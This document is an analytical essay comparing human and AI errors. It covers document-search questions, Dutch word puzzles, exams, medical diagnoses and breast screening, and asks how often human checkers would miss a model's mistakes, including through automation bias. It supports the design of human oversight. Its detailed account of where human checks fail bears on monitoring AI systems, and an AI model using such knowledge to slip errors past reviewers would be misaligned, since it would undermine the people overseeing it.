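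The human error rates in these studies don't apply to real checks. In the 2020 and 2021 studies, people glimpsed pictures, most of them deliberately distorted, and the task required no expertise. Geirhos and colleagues chose 200 milliseconds to limit slower visual processing, and they acknowledge that people might do better with more time. In the study by Kang and colleagues, giving people unlimited time raised their accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and showing them the question first added another 5. A checker normally has both advantages, so would avoid many of the errors that people make after a glimpse.

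The ordinary photographs in the 2020 study resemble everyday work more than its other images do, but they provide the weakest evidence. Only two people were tested on them, and people and networks were both right about 96% of the time, which left few errors to compare.

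## How often language models fail the questions that people fail

The document-search study, *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (March 2026), has 500 questions about 800 PDFs, including financial reports, court filings and staff handbooks. One question was about Minnesota's total excess permit revenue from 2014 to 2019, and answering it meant finding two reports and adding up figures from both.

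The human baseline and the best agent, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, each got about 82% of the questions right. People failed 86 questions, of which Gemini solved 53 and failed 33. Gemini also failed 54 questions that people solved.

| | Gemini right | Gemini wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 360 | 54 | 414 |
| Human wrong | 53 | 33 | 86 |
| Total | 413 | 87 | 500 |

These counts give a κ of 0.25, close to the published 0.24. People failed 33 of the 87 questions that Gemini failed, or 38%, but only 13% of the questions it got right. If their errors were independent, people and Gemini would have shared about 15 failures. The 95% interval for the 38% runs from about 28% to 48%, so the overlap is real but its size is uncertain. A language model graded the answers, and if it wrongly rejected both answers to a question, that question would count as a shared failure.

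### Are the errors complementary?

People solved 414 questions, Gemini solved 413, and both solved 360, so each solved about 87% of the questions the other solved. These counts don't support the organisers' conclusion that people and agents "succeed on largely different questions".

The organisers also suggest, more plausibly, that people and agents working together could do better than either alone. At least one of the two was right on 467 questions, or 93%, compared with the 97% expected if their errors were independent. To reach 93% together, they would have to pick the right answer on all 107 questions where only one of them was right. Choosing between their answers at random would give an accuracy of about 83%, no better than either achieved alone.

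For pairs of agents with similar accuracy, κ was about 0.4 to 0.6, but between GPT and Gemini models it was only about 0.3 to 0.4. The GPT-Gemini range is a better comparison for the human-Gemini κ of 0.24, because agents from different families share less of their design and training. With 500 questions, the 95% interval around the human-Gemini κ is about 0.15 to 0.36, which overlaps the GPT-Gemini range. The selection of questions may also have raised the agreement between agents, and the organisers published no κ between two people.

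Across all the agents, κ with people ranged from 0.06 to 0.24. Unequal accuracy explains some of the low values. The weakest agent, GPT-4.1 Nano, got 19.5% of the questions right, and at that accuracy its κ with people can't exceed about 0.10.

The organisers sorted the wrong answers by how far the solver got. In a retrieval failure, the solver never found the right document. In a navigation failure, the solver found the document but not the right page. In a comprehension failure, the solver found the page but still answered wrongly. Comprehension failures made up 64% of the errors on questions that only the people failed. On questions that only Gemini failed, retrieval and comprehension failures each made up 43%.

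Many of the human errors were reading mistakes. One person who was asked which trousers a dress code banned listed the permitted ones. Another gave the second-largest penalty in a court case instead of the largest. Such mistakes almost disappeared when people received the right pages at the start, so searching may have tired or distracted them even when it succeeded.

Two solvers can make the same kinds of error without failing the same questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had comprehension failures on 8.6% of the questions, compared with 9.4% for people, but no agent had a κ above 0.24 with people.

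Some of the human errors look specific to people. Of the 86 questions that people failed, the agents got 24 right at least 70% of the time on average. The agents did worse on the other 62, so shared difficulty probably explains part of the overlap.

### A lower κ with more overlap

van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, tested people and models on 200 Dutch word puzzles. Each puzzle gives three clues to different meanings of one word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a legal profession all lead to *advocaat*. Nine native speakers took part, and each puzzle got three human answers. On average, 54% of the human answers were right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, got 88.8% right.

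Sol failed more often on the puzzles that people failed. It solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that none of the three people solved, compared with 95.3% of the 57 that all three solved. More than half of its errors fell on those 43 puzzles, although they made up only about a fifth of the set.

The published results make it possible to estimate how often one person would share Sol's errors.

| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | Sol's error rate | Puzzles Sol fails | Of those, one person also fails |
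|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 43 | 27.5% | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| 1 of 3 | 47 | 9.6% | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 of 3 | 53 | 6.6% | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 of 3 | 57 | 4.7% | 2.7 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 11.2% | 22.5 | 16.0 |

The puzzle counts include fractions because van Noord and Voors averaged each model's results over all six orders of the clues. The last column assumes that the person is chosen at random from the three, so a puzzle that only one of them solved counts as two thirds of a failure. On average, that person fails 16.0 of the 22.5 puzzles that Sol fails, or 71%, compared with 46% of all puzzles.

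The same calculation works for other models, and for one person compared with another.

| Compared with one person | Accuracy | κ | Share of its errors the person also makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 39% | 0.18 | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 0.27 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 0.12 | 71% |
| Another person | 54% | 0.33 | 64% |

Sol's κ is less than half that of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, even though a larger share of Sol's errors are on questions that a person also fails. Sol's κ is lower because the gap in accuracy between Sol and people limits it to about 0.26.

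By this estimate, a person is at least as likely to fail a puzzle that Sol failed as one that another person failed. Sol failed too few puzzles to establish whether the difference between 71% and 64% is real. But the result is a reason for caution about strong models in general, because the few items they fail may be ones that most people fail too.

The document-search questions had a higher κ than the puzzles but a conditional error rate of only 38%. Much of the difference in that rate arises because the puzzles were harder for people, who failed 46% of them and only 17% of the document questions. Relative to those rates, people's error rate on items the model failed rose more in the document study, where it roughly doubled.

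Some of the difficulty that people and models share in the puzzles comes from unfamiliar answers. Both did better when the answer was a common word in Dutch newspapers. The correlation between word frequency and success was 0.45 for models and 0.34 for people. A person and a model may both fail an item that depends on obscure knowledge simply because neither has seen it often.

### Exam questions and word games

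Li and colleagues used exam data, which let them compare only how difficult each question was for models and for students. They treated 21 models as a class of examinees, used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for them, and correlated this with its difficulty for real students.

| Test | Correlation with student difficulty | Questions that over 90% of models solved | The same, among the hardest third for students |
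|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing (USMLE) | 0.13 | 76% | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 36% | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 46% | 26% |
| SAT maths | 0.39 | 55% | 32% |

The correlations are weak, especially for the medical exam. For three quarters of the medical questions, at least 19 of the 21 models answered correctly. The questions therefore varied little in difficulty for the models, which limits any correlation. The weak correlation doesn't show that medical students would catch most of the models' errors.

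The remaining questions were more likely than chance to be ones that students found hard. The percentages in the table imply that about 40% of the medical questions that were difficult for several models were in the hardest third for students, compared with 33% if the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated. For SAT maths, the share was about half.

Questions that students found easy but most models failed were very rare. On any test, more than half of the models failed the same question in at most 1.3% of the third that students found easiest. People are best placed to catch errors on easy questions.

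The group mixed weak models such as Llama 2 with much stronger ones such as GPT-5. The strong models made few errors, so the weaker ones largely determined the difficulty ranking. GPT-5 answered about 95% of the medical questions and 98% of the SAT reading and writing questions correctly, and its few errors might follow a different pattern.

Li and colleagues also asked the models to estimate how hard each question would be for students. GPT-4.1's estimates correlated with real difficulty at 0.30 on the medical exam and just under 0.5 on the other three tests, which made them a better predictor than the models' own failures. The average model's estimates predicted difficulty no better than those failures did. An employer who wants to predict which items people will fail could try asking a good model, but would need to check its estimates against real human results.

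Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, found similar correlations in the New York Times Spelling Bee. Players of the game make as many words as they can from seven letters, and every word must contain one particular letter. Tuck and Verma compared results from 10,000 players for each of 58 puzzles with results from seven models in the Qwen3, Claude and GPT families, run at various settings. Models tended to miss the words that many players missed, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.42.

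One exception was "data". When it was an answer, 91% of players found it, but models missed it 94% of the time. Other exceptions were "loll", "papa" and "acai", which models also nearly always missed. Tuck and Verma suspect that models are less likely to produce these words because of their unusual letter patterns, but they did not test this. Most of the model runs used Qwen3, whose best version found only 23% of all valid words, so these models missed most words anyway. Unlike the models, players could also use hints about the first letters and lengths of the remaining words.

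An omission is also harder to notice than a wrong answer. A person who reads a list of 30 correct words will notice that "data" is missing only if they think of it themselves.

### Why some studies find no overlap

In *Humanity's First Exam*, a 2026 test of simple questions, the correlation between human and model accuracy across 19 topics was −0.64. Models almost always solved the logical deduction questions, which were the hardest for people. They did much worse at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Visual mistakes made up about 73% of the models' wrong answers. The 18 models included recent ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so this weakness in vision is current.

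The choice of questions may have exaggerated the contrast. The test includes only questions that at least one of five models failed at least once in four attempts. Models are very good at arithmetic and logic, so it may have taken more awkward questions to make any of them fail in those topics, and people fail awkward questions too. A picture question could make a model fail and still be easy for people. People also worked without calculators, search or copy and paste, which probably lowered their scores more on text and number questions than on picture questions.

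A correlation between topics also can't show whether people and models fail the same questions within a topic. The final test gives some evidence on this, but its questions had passed another filter, which kept only those that at least three of four people solved. Models got 89% right on the questions that all four people solved, and 93% on those that three solved. These figures imply that a person would fail about 7% of the questions a model failed, slightly less than the 9% they failed across the whole test.

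The filter had already removed the questions that most people failed, so this result, which looks ideal for an employer, provides no evidence about harder work.

People and models sometimes made the same kind of mistake. Three of four people answered a question about an event that never happened by naming a real treaty. In about 8% of the models' wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the standard solution to a familiar puzzle whose details had changed. A checker used to the standard puzzle could also mistake its solution for the right answer.

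In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short written answers to the same ten school questions. Hardy asked whether models agreed less with human scorers on the questions where human scorers agreed less with one another. The estimated effect was almost zero, and some of the questions that people scored most consistently were among the hardest for models to score.

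With only ten questions, this result can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. It is still surprising, because the human scores serve as the answer key. When two people score an answer differently, a model can't match both, which alone should lower its agreement with people on the questions they disagree about. Hardy did find that models agreed less with people on reading questions than on science questions. But scorers can agree and still be wrong, and the study doesn't show how often a person and a model both score an answer wrongly.

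The studies therefore disagree partly because they measured different things and chose their items differently. Only two, one on documents and one on Dutch puzzles, allow an estimate for one person and didn't filter out the questions people failed. Both found more shared failures than chance would produce. The correlations from exams and word games also suggest shared failures, but only weakly. The clearest evidence that models and people make different errors comes from pictures, where models still fail at things most people find easy.

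All these results also depend on which people were tested. The Dutch puzzlers were volunteers, the exam candidates were students and the Spelling Bee players had chosen to play. A champion puzzler would fail far fewer of the puzzles Sol missed than the average volunteer would, so the 71% doesn't apply to a checker with special skill.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Liu and colleagues used four-option questions to test whether models choose the same wrong answers as students. Students got about 60% right on average. The models were ten versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, all from 2024.

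When a model chose a wrong option, it picked the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among the Qwen models, the share rose from 52% for the smallest to 59% for the largest, which made a quarter as many errors. At least in this family, the models' errors did not become less like students' errors as the models improved.

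The results depended heavily on the format. Liu and colleagues also scored the text of each option without showing the model the alternatives. With this method, the models picked the most common wrong answer only 39% to 44% of the time, and the largest Qwen model made about three times as many errors as when it chose letters. Students see all the options together, so the letter results are a better guide to whether a model and a student would choose the same answer.

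These percentages should be compared with students' choices as well as with chance, because students who get a question wrong don't all choose the same option either. Liu and colleagues did not publish a figure for how often such a student picks the most common wrong answer, but their alignment scores, together with how often the models chose each option, give a rough estimate of 55%. The larger models would then be about as likely as an individual student to choose that answer when they get a question wrong.

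The estimate also implies that if one student and the largest Qwen model both got a question wrong, they would choose the same wrong option roughly 43% of the time. Comparing their answers would show that they chose different options in the other 57% or so of shared failures.

None of this shows how often students fail the questions that a model fails. The document-search and puzzle studies count shared failures, but those counts don't show whether the wrong answers matched.

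The better of the two people who attempted all 200 Dutch puzzles had 79 answers initially marked wrong, but 47 of these were blank and so could not have matched a wrong word from Sol. Sol's wrong answers usually fitted two of the three clues. Someone who couldn't think of any word could still check Sol's suggestion against each clue and notice the one that didn't fit.

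## How far experts and models share mistakes

Doctors who check a model's diagnoses have more relevant training than the students and volunteers in most of the studies above, but they also miss many of the cases that models miss. The largest comparison, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals post cases for others to diagnose. Almost 3,700 physicians, more than half of them still in specialist training, had submitted 40,762 answers, or about 19 per case.

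The researchers gave the same cases to five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each to rank its five most likely diagnoses. Physicians could submit one diagnosis or a ranked list. Software then matched every answer to a standard medical vocabulary, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as the same diagnosis.

Individual physicians left the right diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases. The next table shows the models with the fewest and the most omissions. Zöller and colleagues give the rates in the table as ranges across the five models, and the table pairs the ends of those ranges in the only way that fits their other figures.

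| | Model with fewest omissions | Model with most omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Model omits the right diagnosis | 34% of cases | 54% of cases |
| Of those, one physician lists it | 30% | 38% |
| Of those, one physician also omits it | 70% | 62% |
| Of those, five physicians together list it | 55% | 65% |
| Of those, five physicians together also omit it | 45% | 35% |
| κ between the model and one physician | 0.29 | 0.28 |

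### Two readings of the same figures

Zöller and colleagues stress that physicians and models complement each other. The average physician was less accurate than four of the five models, but listed the right diagnosis in about a third of the cases a model missed, usually ranking it first. To combine lists, the researchers gave a diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. They then weighted the points by how accurate each source had been on other cases. Adding one physician's list improved every model's results.

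Pooling diagnoses works partly because wrong answers tend to differ. When a physician and a model both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, they chose the same one less often than two models did. Because the vocabulary contains more than 83,000 disorders, points add up for the correct diagnosis but rarely for any wrong one.

Physicians may catch fewer of a model's omissions than a hospital would expect from their overall accuracy. Single physicians missed the right diagnosis in 62% to 70% of the cases the models missed, compared with 49% of all cases. In 1,000 cases, the best model would omit the right diagnosis 340 times. A physician whose errors were independent of the model's would list it in about 173 of those cases, but these physicians would list it in only about 102.

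Both readings are correct. A second list that helps in only a minority of the cases the model misses can still improve a pooled answer, but as a check it would let most of the model's errors through.

Because wrong answers differ, a physician who answered first and then followed up every mismatch with the model would miss fewer errors than one would expect from the 62% to 70% figure. This would take extra work, because a physician and a model ranked the right diagnosis differently in about half of all cases.

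Groups of five physicians did much better, missing only 22% of all cases. But they missed 35% to 45% of the cases that a model missed, which is 1.6 to 2 times their overall rate. For single physicians, the ratio was 1.3 to 1.4. Like a majority vote, pooling leaves mostly the errors that people share, so adding physicians to check a model helps less than it would if their errors were independent of the model's.

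The physicians' 49% is probably higher than it would be in a clinic. Physicians who named a single diagnosis had one chance to be right, while the models always had five. The platform's editors also chose cases for their educational value, which may have excluded both routine cases and the hardest ones.

### Rare bone diseases

Stronger models make fewer errors, so there are fewer to study. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, wrote one short case for each of 40 rare diseases that affect bones, joints or movement. A group of 27 intermediate and a group of 15 senior orthopaedic physicians tried to diagnose all 40 cases from the text alone, without reference books. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 36 right. The table counts a group of physicians as right on a case if more than half of its members were.

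| Cases | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Majority of the senior group | Majority of the intermediate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Right | Right | Right |
| 7 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 13 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Both groups failed all four cases that the model failed. Even so, κ between the model and the senior majority is only 0.26, the highest value their unequal accuracies allow.

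The model failed only four cases, which is too few to show much. The senior group failed 17 of the 40 cases, so the probability that it would fail all four of those by chance is 2.6%. For the intermediate group, which failed 24, the probability is 12%. The 95% Wilson interval for four out of four runs from 51% to 100%. The intermediate group's result adds little to the senior group's, because cases that are hard for senior physicians are usually hard for less senior ones too.

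A majority result also hides correct answers from individual physicians. If six of the 15 senior physicians had solved a case, the group would still count as failing it, although any of the six could have corrected the model. Strict marking may also have added some shared errors. The answer "dystonia" got no credit when the correct one was "primary hereditary dystonia", so a physician and a model that both gave the broader name would share an error, even though their answer pointed towards the right disease. Both groups did much better after seeing the model's suggestions, but only their first answers show which mistakes they make without help.

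### Different weaknesses in gastrointestinal cases

Experts have specialities, and general-purpose models have different strengths. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, gave 67 difficult cases with digestive symptoms to 22 gastroenterologists and seven models. A digestive disease caused the symptoms in 25 cases, and something else, such as a blood or immune disorder, caused them in the other 42.

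| Right as the most likely diagnosis | Digestive diseases | Other diseases |
|---|---|---|
| 22 gastroenterologists | 32% | 20% |
| Seven models | 21% | 34% |

The experts and models had opposite strengths, which tends to reduce the mistakes they share across a mixture of cases, as in Littlewood and Miller's theory. It also matters who checks the model's answers. On the 25 cases of digestive disease, the best gastroenterologist was right 64% of the time and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 45%, although a gap that size could be luck with so few cases. The same gastroenterologist would be a less promising checker on the other 42 cases.

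Yang and colleagues also compared the causes of errors. Five of the physicians classified their own mistakes and attributed 64% of them to gaps in knowledge. Knowledge gaps caused only 0% to 4% of the three best models' errors, which mostly came from ignoring or misreading a clue in the case. Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, had more knowledge gaps (19% and 32% of their errors), so the causes of their errors were closer to the physicians' than those of the better models were.

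Experts and models can get the same case wrong for different reasons, but those reasons suggest how to make a check more useful. Physicians who consulted books, search engines or colleagues were right 38% of the time, compared with 19% for those who didn't. The physicians chose when to look things up, so the consultation may not explain the whole difference.

### Cancers that radiologists and software both miss

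Breast screening data provide a full two-by-two table comparing experts at work with a model. In *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 454 women who had cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. They ran a commercial program, Lunit INSIGHT MMG, on each woman's last mammogram before the second diagnosis and compared the results with the radiologist's original report.

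| | Software found the cancer | Software missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist found it | 205 | 38 | 243 |
| Radiologist missed it | 66 | 145 | 211 |
| Total | 271 | 183 | 454 |

κ is 0.54, well above the 0.29 for written cases. Radiologists missed 79% of the cancers that the software missed, but only 24% of those it found.

Part of this overlap probably comes from the images rather than from how radiologists or the model read them. Ultrasound, other scans or physical examination revealed the 211 cancers that radiologists had missed, and some of those may not have been visible on the mammogram. If 100 of the 145 shared misses were not visible, excluding those 100 would lower κ to about 0.27.

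It is plausible that so many cancers are invisible on mammograms. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists looked back at the screening images of 46 women whose cancers were found between screenings. They classified 41% of the images as true negatives, meaning they still saw no sign of cancer. A second person reading the same mammogram can't catch such a cancer, but an ultrasound might.

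Radiologists shared few of the software's false alarms, however. The software wrongly flagged 28 of 454 women without a new cancer, and radiologists had read 25 of those 28 mammograms as clear. A radiologist might therefore dismiss most of the software's false alarms but also miss most of the cancers it misses. A single agreement rate for all the women would not show this difference.

Radiologists also tend to miss the cancers that the same software misses in test sets. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared an earlier version of the software with 1,258 readers in Britain's National Health Service. The test sets contained 328 cancers, and the software did not mark 13 of them at all. The median miss rate among human readers was 63% for those 13, compared with an average of 17% for all the cancers.

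The software marked another 28 cancers but scored them too low to recall the patient. At least one of these was easy for people, since only 9% of readers missed it. If readers missed the 28 at their average rate of 17%, they would miss about 31% of all 41 cancers that the software failed to recall, which is nearly twice their overall rate but far below 63%.

In two small studies, the cancers that AI software missed were typically smaller than those that human readers missed. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which the software and at least one reader had disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for those the software missed and 21 mm for those that people missed. Because the study included only disagreements, it can't show how common shared misses are. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched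 double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested another program. The eight cancers it missed averaged about 10 mm, and the 15 that at least one of five radiologists missed averaged about 16 mm.

When software checks a radiologist's work, the relevant figure is the share of the radiologist's misses that the software repeats. In the table by Jung and colleagues, the software repeated 145 of 211 misses, or 69%. In the review of 46 cancers, the program failed to locate 65%. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) reports that the software repeated 15 of 18 misses among women who had had breast surgery or had markers from an earlier biopsy.

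### Predicting research results

Experts and models seem to share fewer difficulties when they predict experimental results. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test with 200 items. Each item shows two versions of a neuroscience paper's abstract, one real and one with the findings changed, and the task is to pick the real one. The 171 neuroscientists averaged 63%, and the 15 models averaged 81%.

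The rank correlation between the items that experts and a model found hard was only 0.15 on average. Between two models, it was 0.75.

Noise explains some of that gap. Each item had only about five expert answers, and a guess between two options is right half the time. Suppose the experts' true success rate varied between items with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With five answers per item, a true correlation of 0.25 would then appear as about 0.15. The comparison between models avoids this noise because Luo and colleagues scored each item by how much more probability a model assigned to the real version than to the false one. Even after correcting for noise of this size, the experts' correlation with models would be far below 0.75.

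A weak correlation doesn't make these experts a strong check on a model. Even if their errors were independent of the model's, they would fail on 37% of the items it got wrong. They would also disagree with it on many items it got right, and would need some way to tell those disagreements from the ones where the model was wrong. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) addresses this by giving more weight to whichever is more confident, the person or the model. It uses a separate set of 100 items on which the models' lead over people was smaller, because people may have little to add when the lead is large.

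### Forecasting world events

Forecasts need a different measure of error, because a forecaster gives a probability instead of an answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with added noise.

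This correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks, because both errors depend on the same outcome. If two forecasters picked every probability at random between 0 and 1, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75 even though their forecasts were unrelated. A fairer test would correlate the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't, which removes the effect of the outcome.

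Spiro also looked for signs that models had influenced people. On 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts. But both were also moving towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for this, no clear influence remained (p = 0.36). The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out influence. Metaculus forecasters also have less reason than most people to defer to these models, since the crowd's average squared error was 0.084 and the best model's was 0.161.

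Before ChatGPT, the crowd and the models overestimated the likelihood of events in much the same topics, above all technology. The correlation across five topics was 0.87, and Spiro suggests that the models learned people's existing biases from their training data. Shared outcomes may again explain the similarity. If few of the technologies in the questions arrived on time, anyone who gave them moderate odds would have overestimated them. The similarity disappeared in later questions, but there were only 60 of these and only five topics, so the change could easily be due to chance.

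### Does the overlap grow as models improve?

The answer depends on which errors a better model stops making. In the table used to calculate κ, the human failed on 48 of the model's 100 errors and could solve the other 52. Suppose a new version makes only 50 of those errors. If the improvement is unrelated to what people find hard, the human will fail on about 24 of the 50, which is still 48%. If the new version fixes 40 of the items the human could solve and 10 of the items the human failed, the human will fail on 38 of the remaining 50, or 76%. Fewer errors get past the human than before, but the human now catches only 12 errors instead of 52, so the check is much less useful.

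The diagnoses collected by Zöller and colleagues show a mild version of this second pattern. A physician also missed 62% of the cases missed by the model with the most omissions, and 70% of those missed by the model with the fewest. The share of all cases that both missed fell from about a third to about a quarter. κ barely changed, so it would not have revealed these changes. Adding a physician's list of diagnoses also helped the best model least.

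The rise was steeper for the Dutch word puzzles, from 54% for the weakest of three models to 71% for the strongest. In the orthopaedic cases and the 13 unmarked cancers, most experts also failed on the cases that a strong system got wrong. This fits the same pattern, but neither study shows a trend.

Picture questions are the main exception, since even the recent models in *Humanity's First Exam* failed some that most people find easy. A model can improve greatly at medicine or mathematics and still have a weakness that any attentive person would notice. The overlap between expert and model mistakes may grow in one part of a job and stay low in another, and an average over the whole job would hide that difference.

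Most of this evidence compares different models on one set of cases, and those models differed in more than accuracy. The medical models are also well behind today's. Researchers could test the trend directly by collecting new models' answers to the 2,133 cases, since the physicians' answers already exist. They would first need to check that the cases and their solutions were not in the new models' training data.

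## Whether overlap in solving predicts what checkers miss

The physicians in the study by Zöller and colleagues never saw a model's diagnosis, so the study did not test whether they would accept a wrong one. They missed the right answer in 62% to 70% of the cases a model failed. A hospital that uses those percentages to estimate how often physicians would miss a model's errors is assuming that physicians who get a case wrong on their own would also approve the model's wrong diagnosis.

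That assumption can fail in either direction. People can catch errors on items they couldn't solve and miss errors on items they could, as in the examples of the two primes and the contract summary. A capable checker may miss an error because seeing the answer pulls them towards it, which psychologists call anchoring, or automation bias when the answer comes from a machine. A hurried checker may also miss an error because they don't solve the item at all.

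A simple formula shows how these effects combine. Let c be the conditional error rate. Let r be the share of errors that a checker recognises among the items they would have failed alone, and p the share they let through among the items they would have solved. Then

miss rate = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)p

In the table used to calculate κ, the conditional error rate (c) was 48%. If the model's answers are easy to verify, checkers might catch 75% of its errors on items they would have got wrong themselves (r) and miss 5% of its errors on items they would have got right (p). Their overall miss rate would then be about 15%. A hurried checker with an r of 10% and a p of 50% would miss about 69%. The miss rate can therefore be higher or lower than the conditional error rate.

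### Advisers with different errors

In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) came close to testing the assumption directly. They created machine advisers that were equally accurate but made different errors. Participants judged whether a person in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again.

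About 100 people per task first answered all 50 items, so the researchers could see which ones people found hard. The researchers then created three advisers by flipping some of the correct answers. One adviser was wrong only on the items that people failed most often, another only on those that people found easiest, and the third on random items. Another 596 people answered each item, saw an adviser's answer and then gave a final answer. For the first 25 items, they also learned whether they and the adviser had been right.

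The published results make it possible to estimate what happened on the items the adviser got wrong.

| Adviser's errors | People wrong before advice (c) | Switched to the wrong answer, among those who were right (p) | People wrong after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like people's | 72% | 34% | 82% |
| Random | 35% | 21% | 48% |
| Unlike people's | 9% | 12% | 20% |

The first column of percentages comes from the two accuracies and how often people's first answers matched the adviser's. The second comes from the study's regression.

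Overlap in solving predicted the final errors well. Each 10-percentage-point rise in the conditional error rate came with a rise of about 10 points in wrong final answers. The design partly explains this, because people committed to an answer first and abandoned only about 1.5% of the answers that the adviser agreed with. Nearly all the shared mistakes therefore remained in the final answers. The advisers also gave no reasons, so people had little to check. A model that explains its answer gives a checker more chances to recognise a mistake, but the explanation might also persuade them that a wrong answer is right.

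Wrong advice influenced participants almost three times as strongly when the adviser's errors resembled people's. Participants rated that adviser as more useful and more accurate than the one with unusual errors, although the two were equally accurate. They also followed its correct advice more often (47% of the time, compared with 36%), so they seem to have trusted it more in general, without getting better at telling its good advice from its bad. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that people may see human-like mistakes as less serious. If so, such mistakes are harder to catch because people make more of them on their own and are more willing to accept the rest from an adviser.

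Real models fall somewhere between these deliberately extreme advisers. The participants were members of the public, and professionals may react differently to a mistake in their own field.

### Doctors with wrong suggestions

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors read 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. Some markings were false alarms, such as one on a harmless widening where one artery branches off another. The next table shows how often the doctors rated the scans with false alarms as at least slightly suspicious.

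| Readers | Without AI | With the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 37% | 77% |
| Moderately experienced | 40% | 53% |
| Very experienced | 37% | 37% |

Without AI, the inexperienced and very experienced readers did equally well on these scans. With AI, the inexperienced readers were suspicious twice as often, while the very experienced readers were suspicious as often as before. If any suspicion counts as an error, the two groups had the same conditional error rate but very different miss rates. In the formula's terms, the false alarms turned a net 63% of the inexperienced readers' correct ratings into errors, and a net 0% of the very experienced readers'. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so a few individuals may account for part of the difference.

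In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions affected experts too. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
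|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These gaps are large, but they can't be converted directly into p. They compare different mammograms, so they include any difference in difficulty. Correct suggestions may also have helped the radiologists, in which case their accuracy without AI would have been lower than the figures in the first column. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the percentages to practice because the AI was simulated.

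Without an unaided baseline, researchers can easily attribute mistakes to the AI that people would have made anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested doctors in specialist training and counted automation bias whenever an answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. That rule also counts a doctor who would have chosen the same wrong answer alone. It measures how often doctors miss the AI's errors, which is what an employer needs, but it can't separate shared mistakes from those the suggestion caused.

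### Orthopaedic diagnoses before and after help

In Li and colleagues' study of rare bone diseases, 42 orthopaedic physicians first diagnosed all 40 cases alone, which provides an unaided baseline. They then saw Claude Sonnet 4.5's main diagnosis, five alternatives and a brief rationale for each case, and diagnosed it again. The researchers warned them that the suggestions might be wrong.

| Who was right (a group counts as right if more than half its members were) | Cases before | Cases after |
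|---|---|---|
| Claude and both groups | 16 | 27 |
| Claude and the senior group | 7 | 5 |
| Claude only | 13 | 4 |
| Senior group only | 0 | 1 |
| Nobody | 4 | 3 |

Claude and both groups had misdiagnosed four of the same cases, and both groups still misdiagnosed three of them afterwards. The exception was asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy, which most of the senior physicians now diagnosed correctly. Claude had listed this disease among its alternatives, so the physicians could choose it. They could not have done so if the interface had shown only the main diagnosis.

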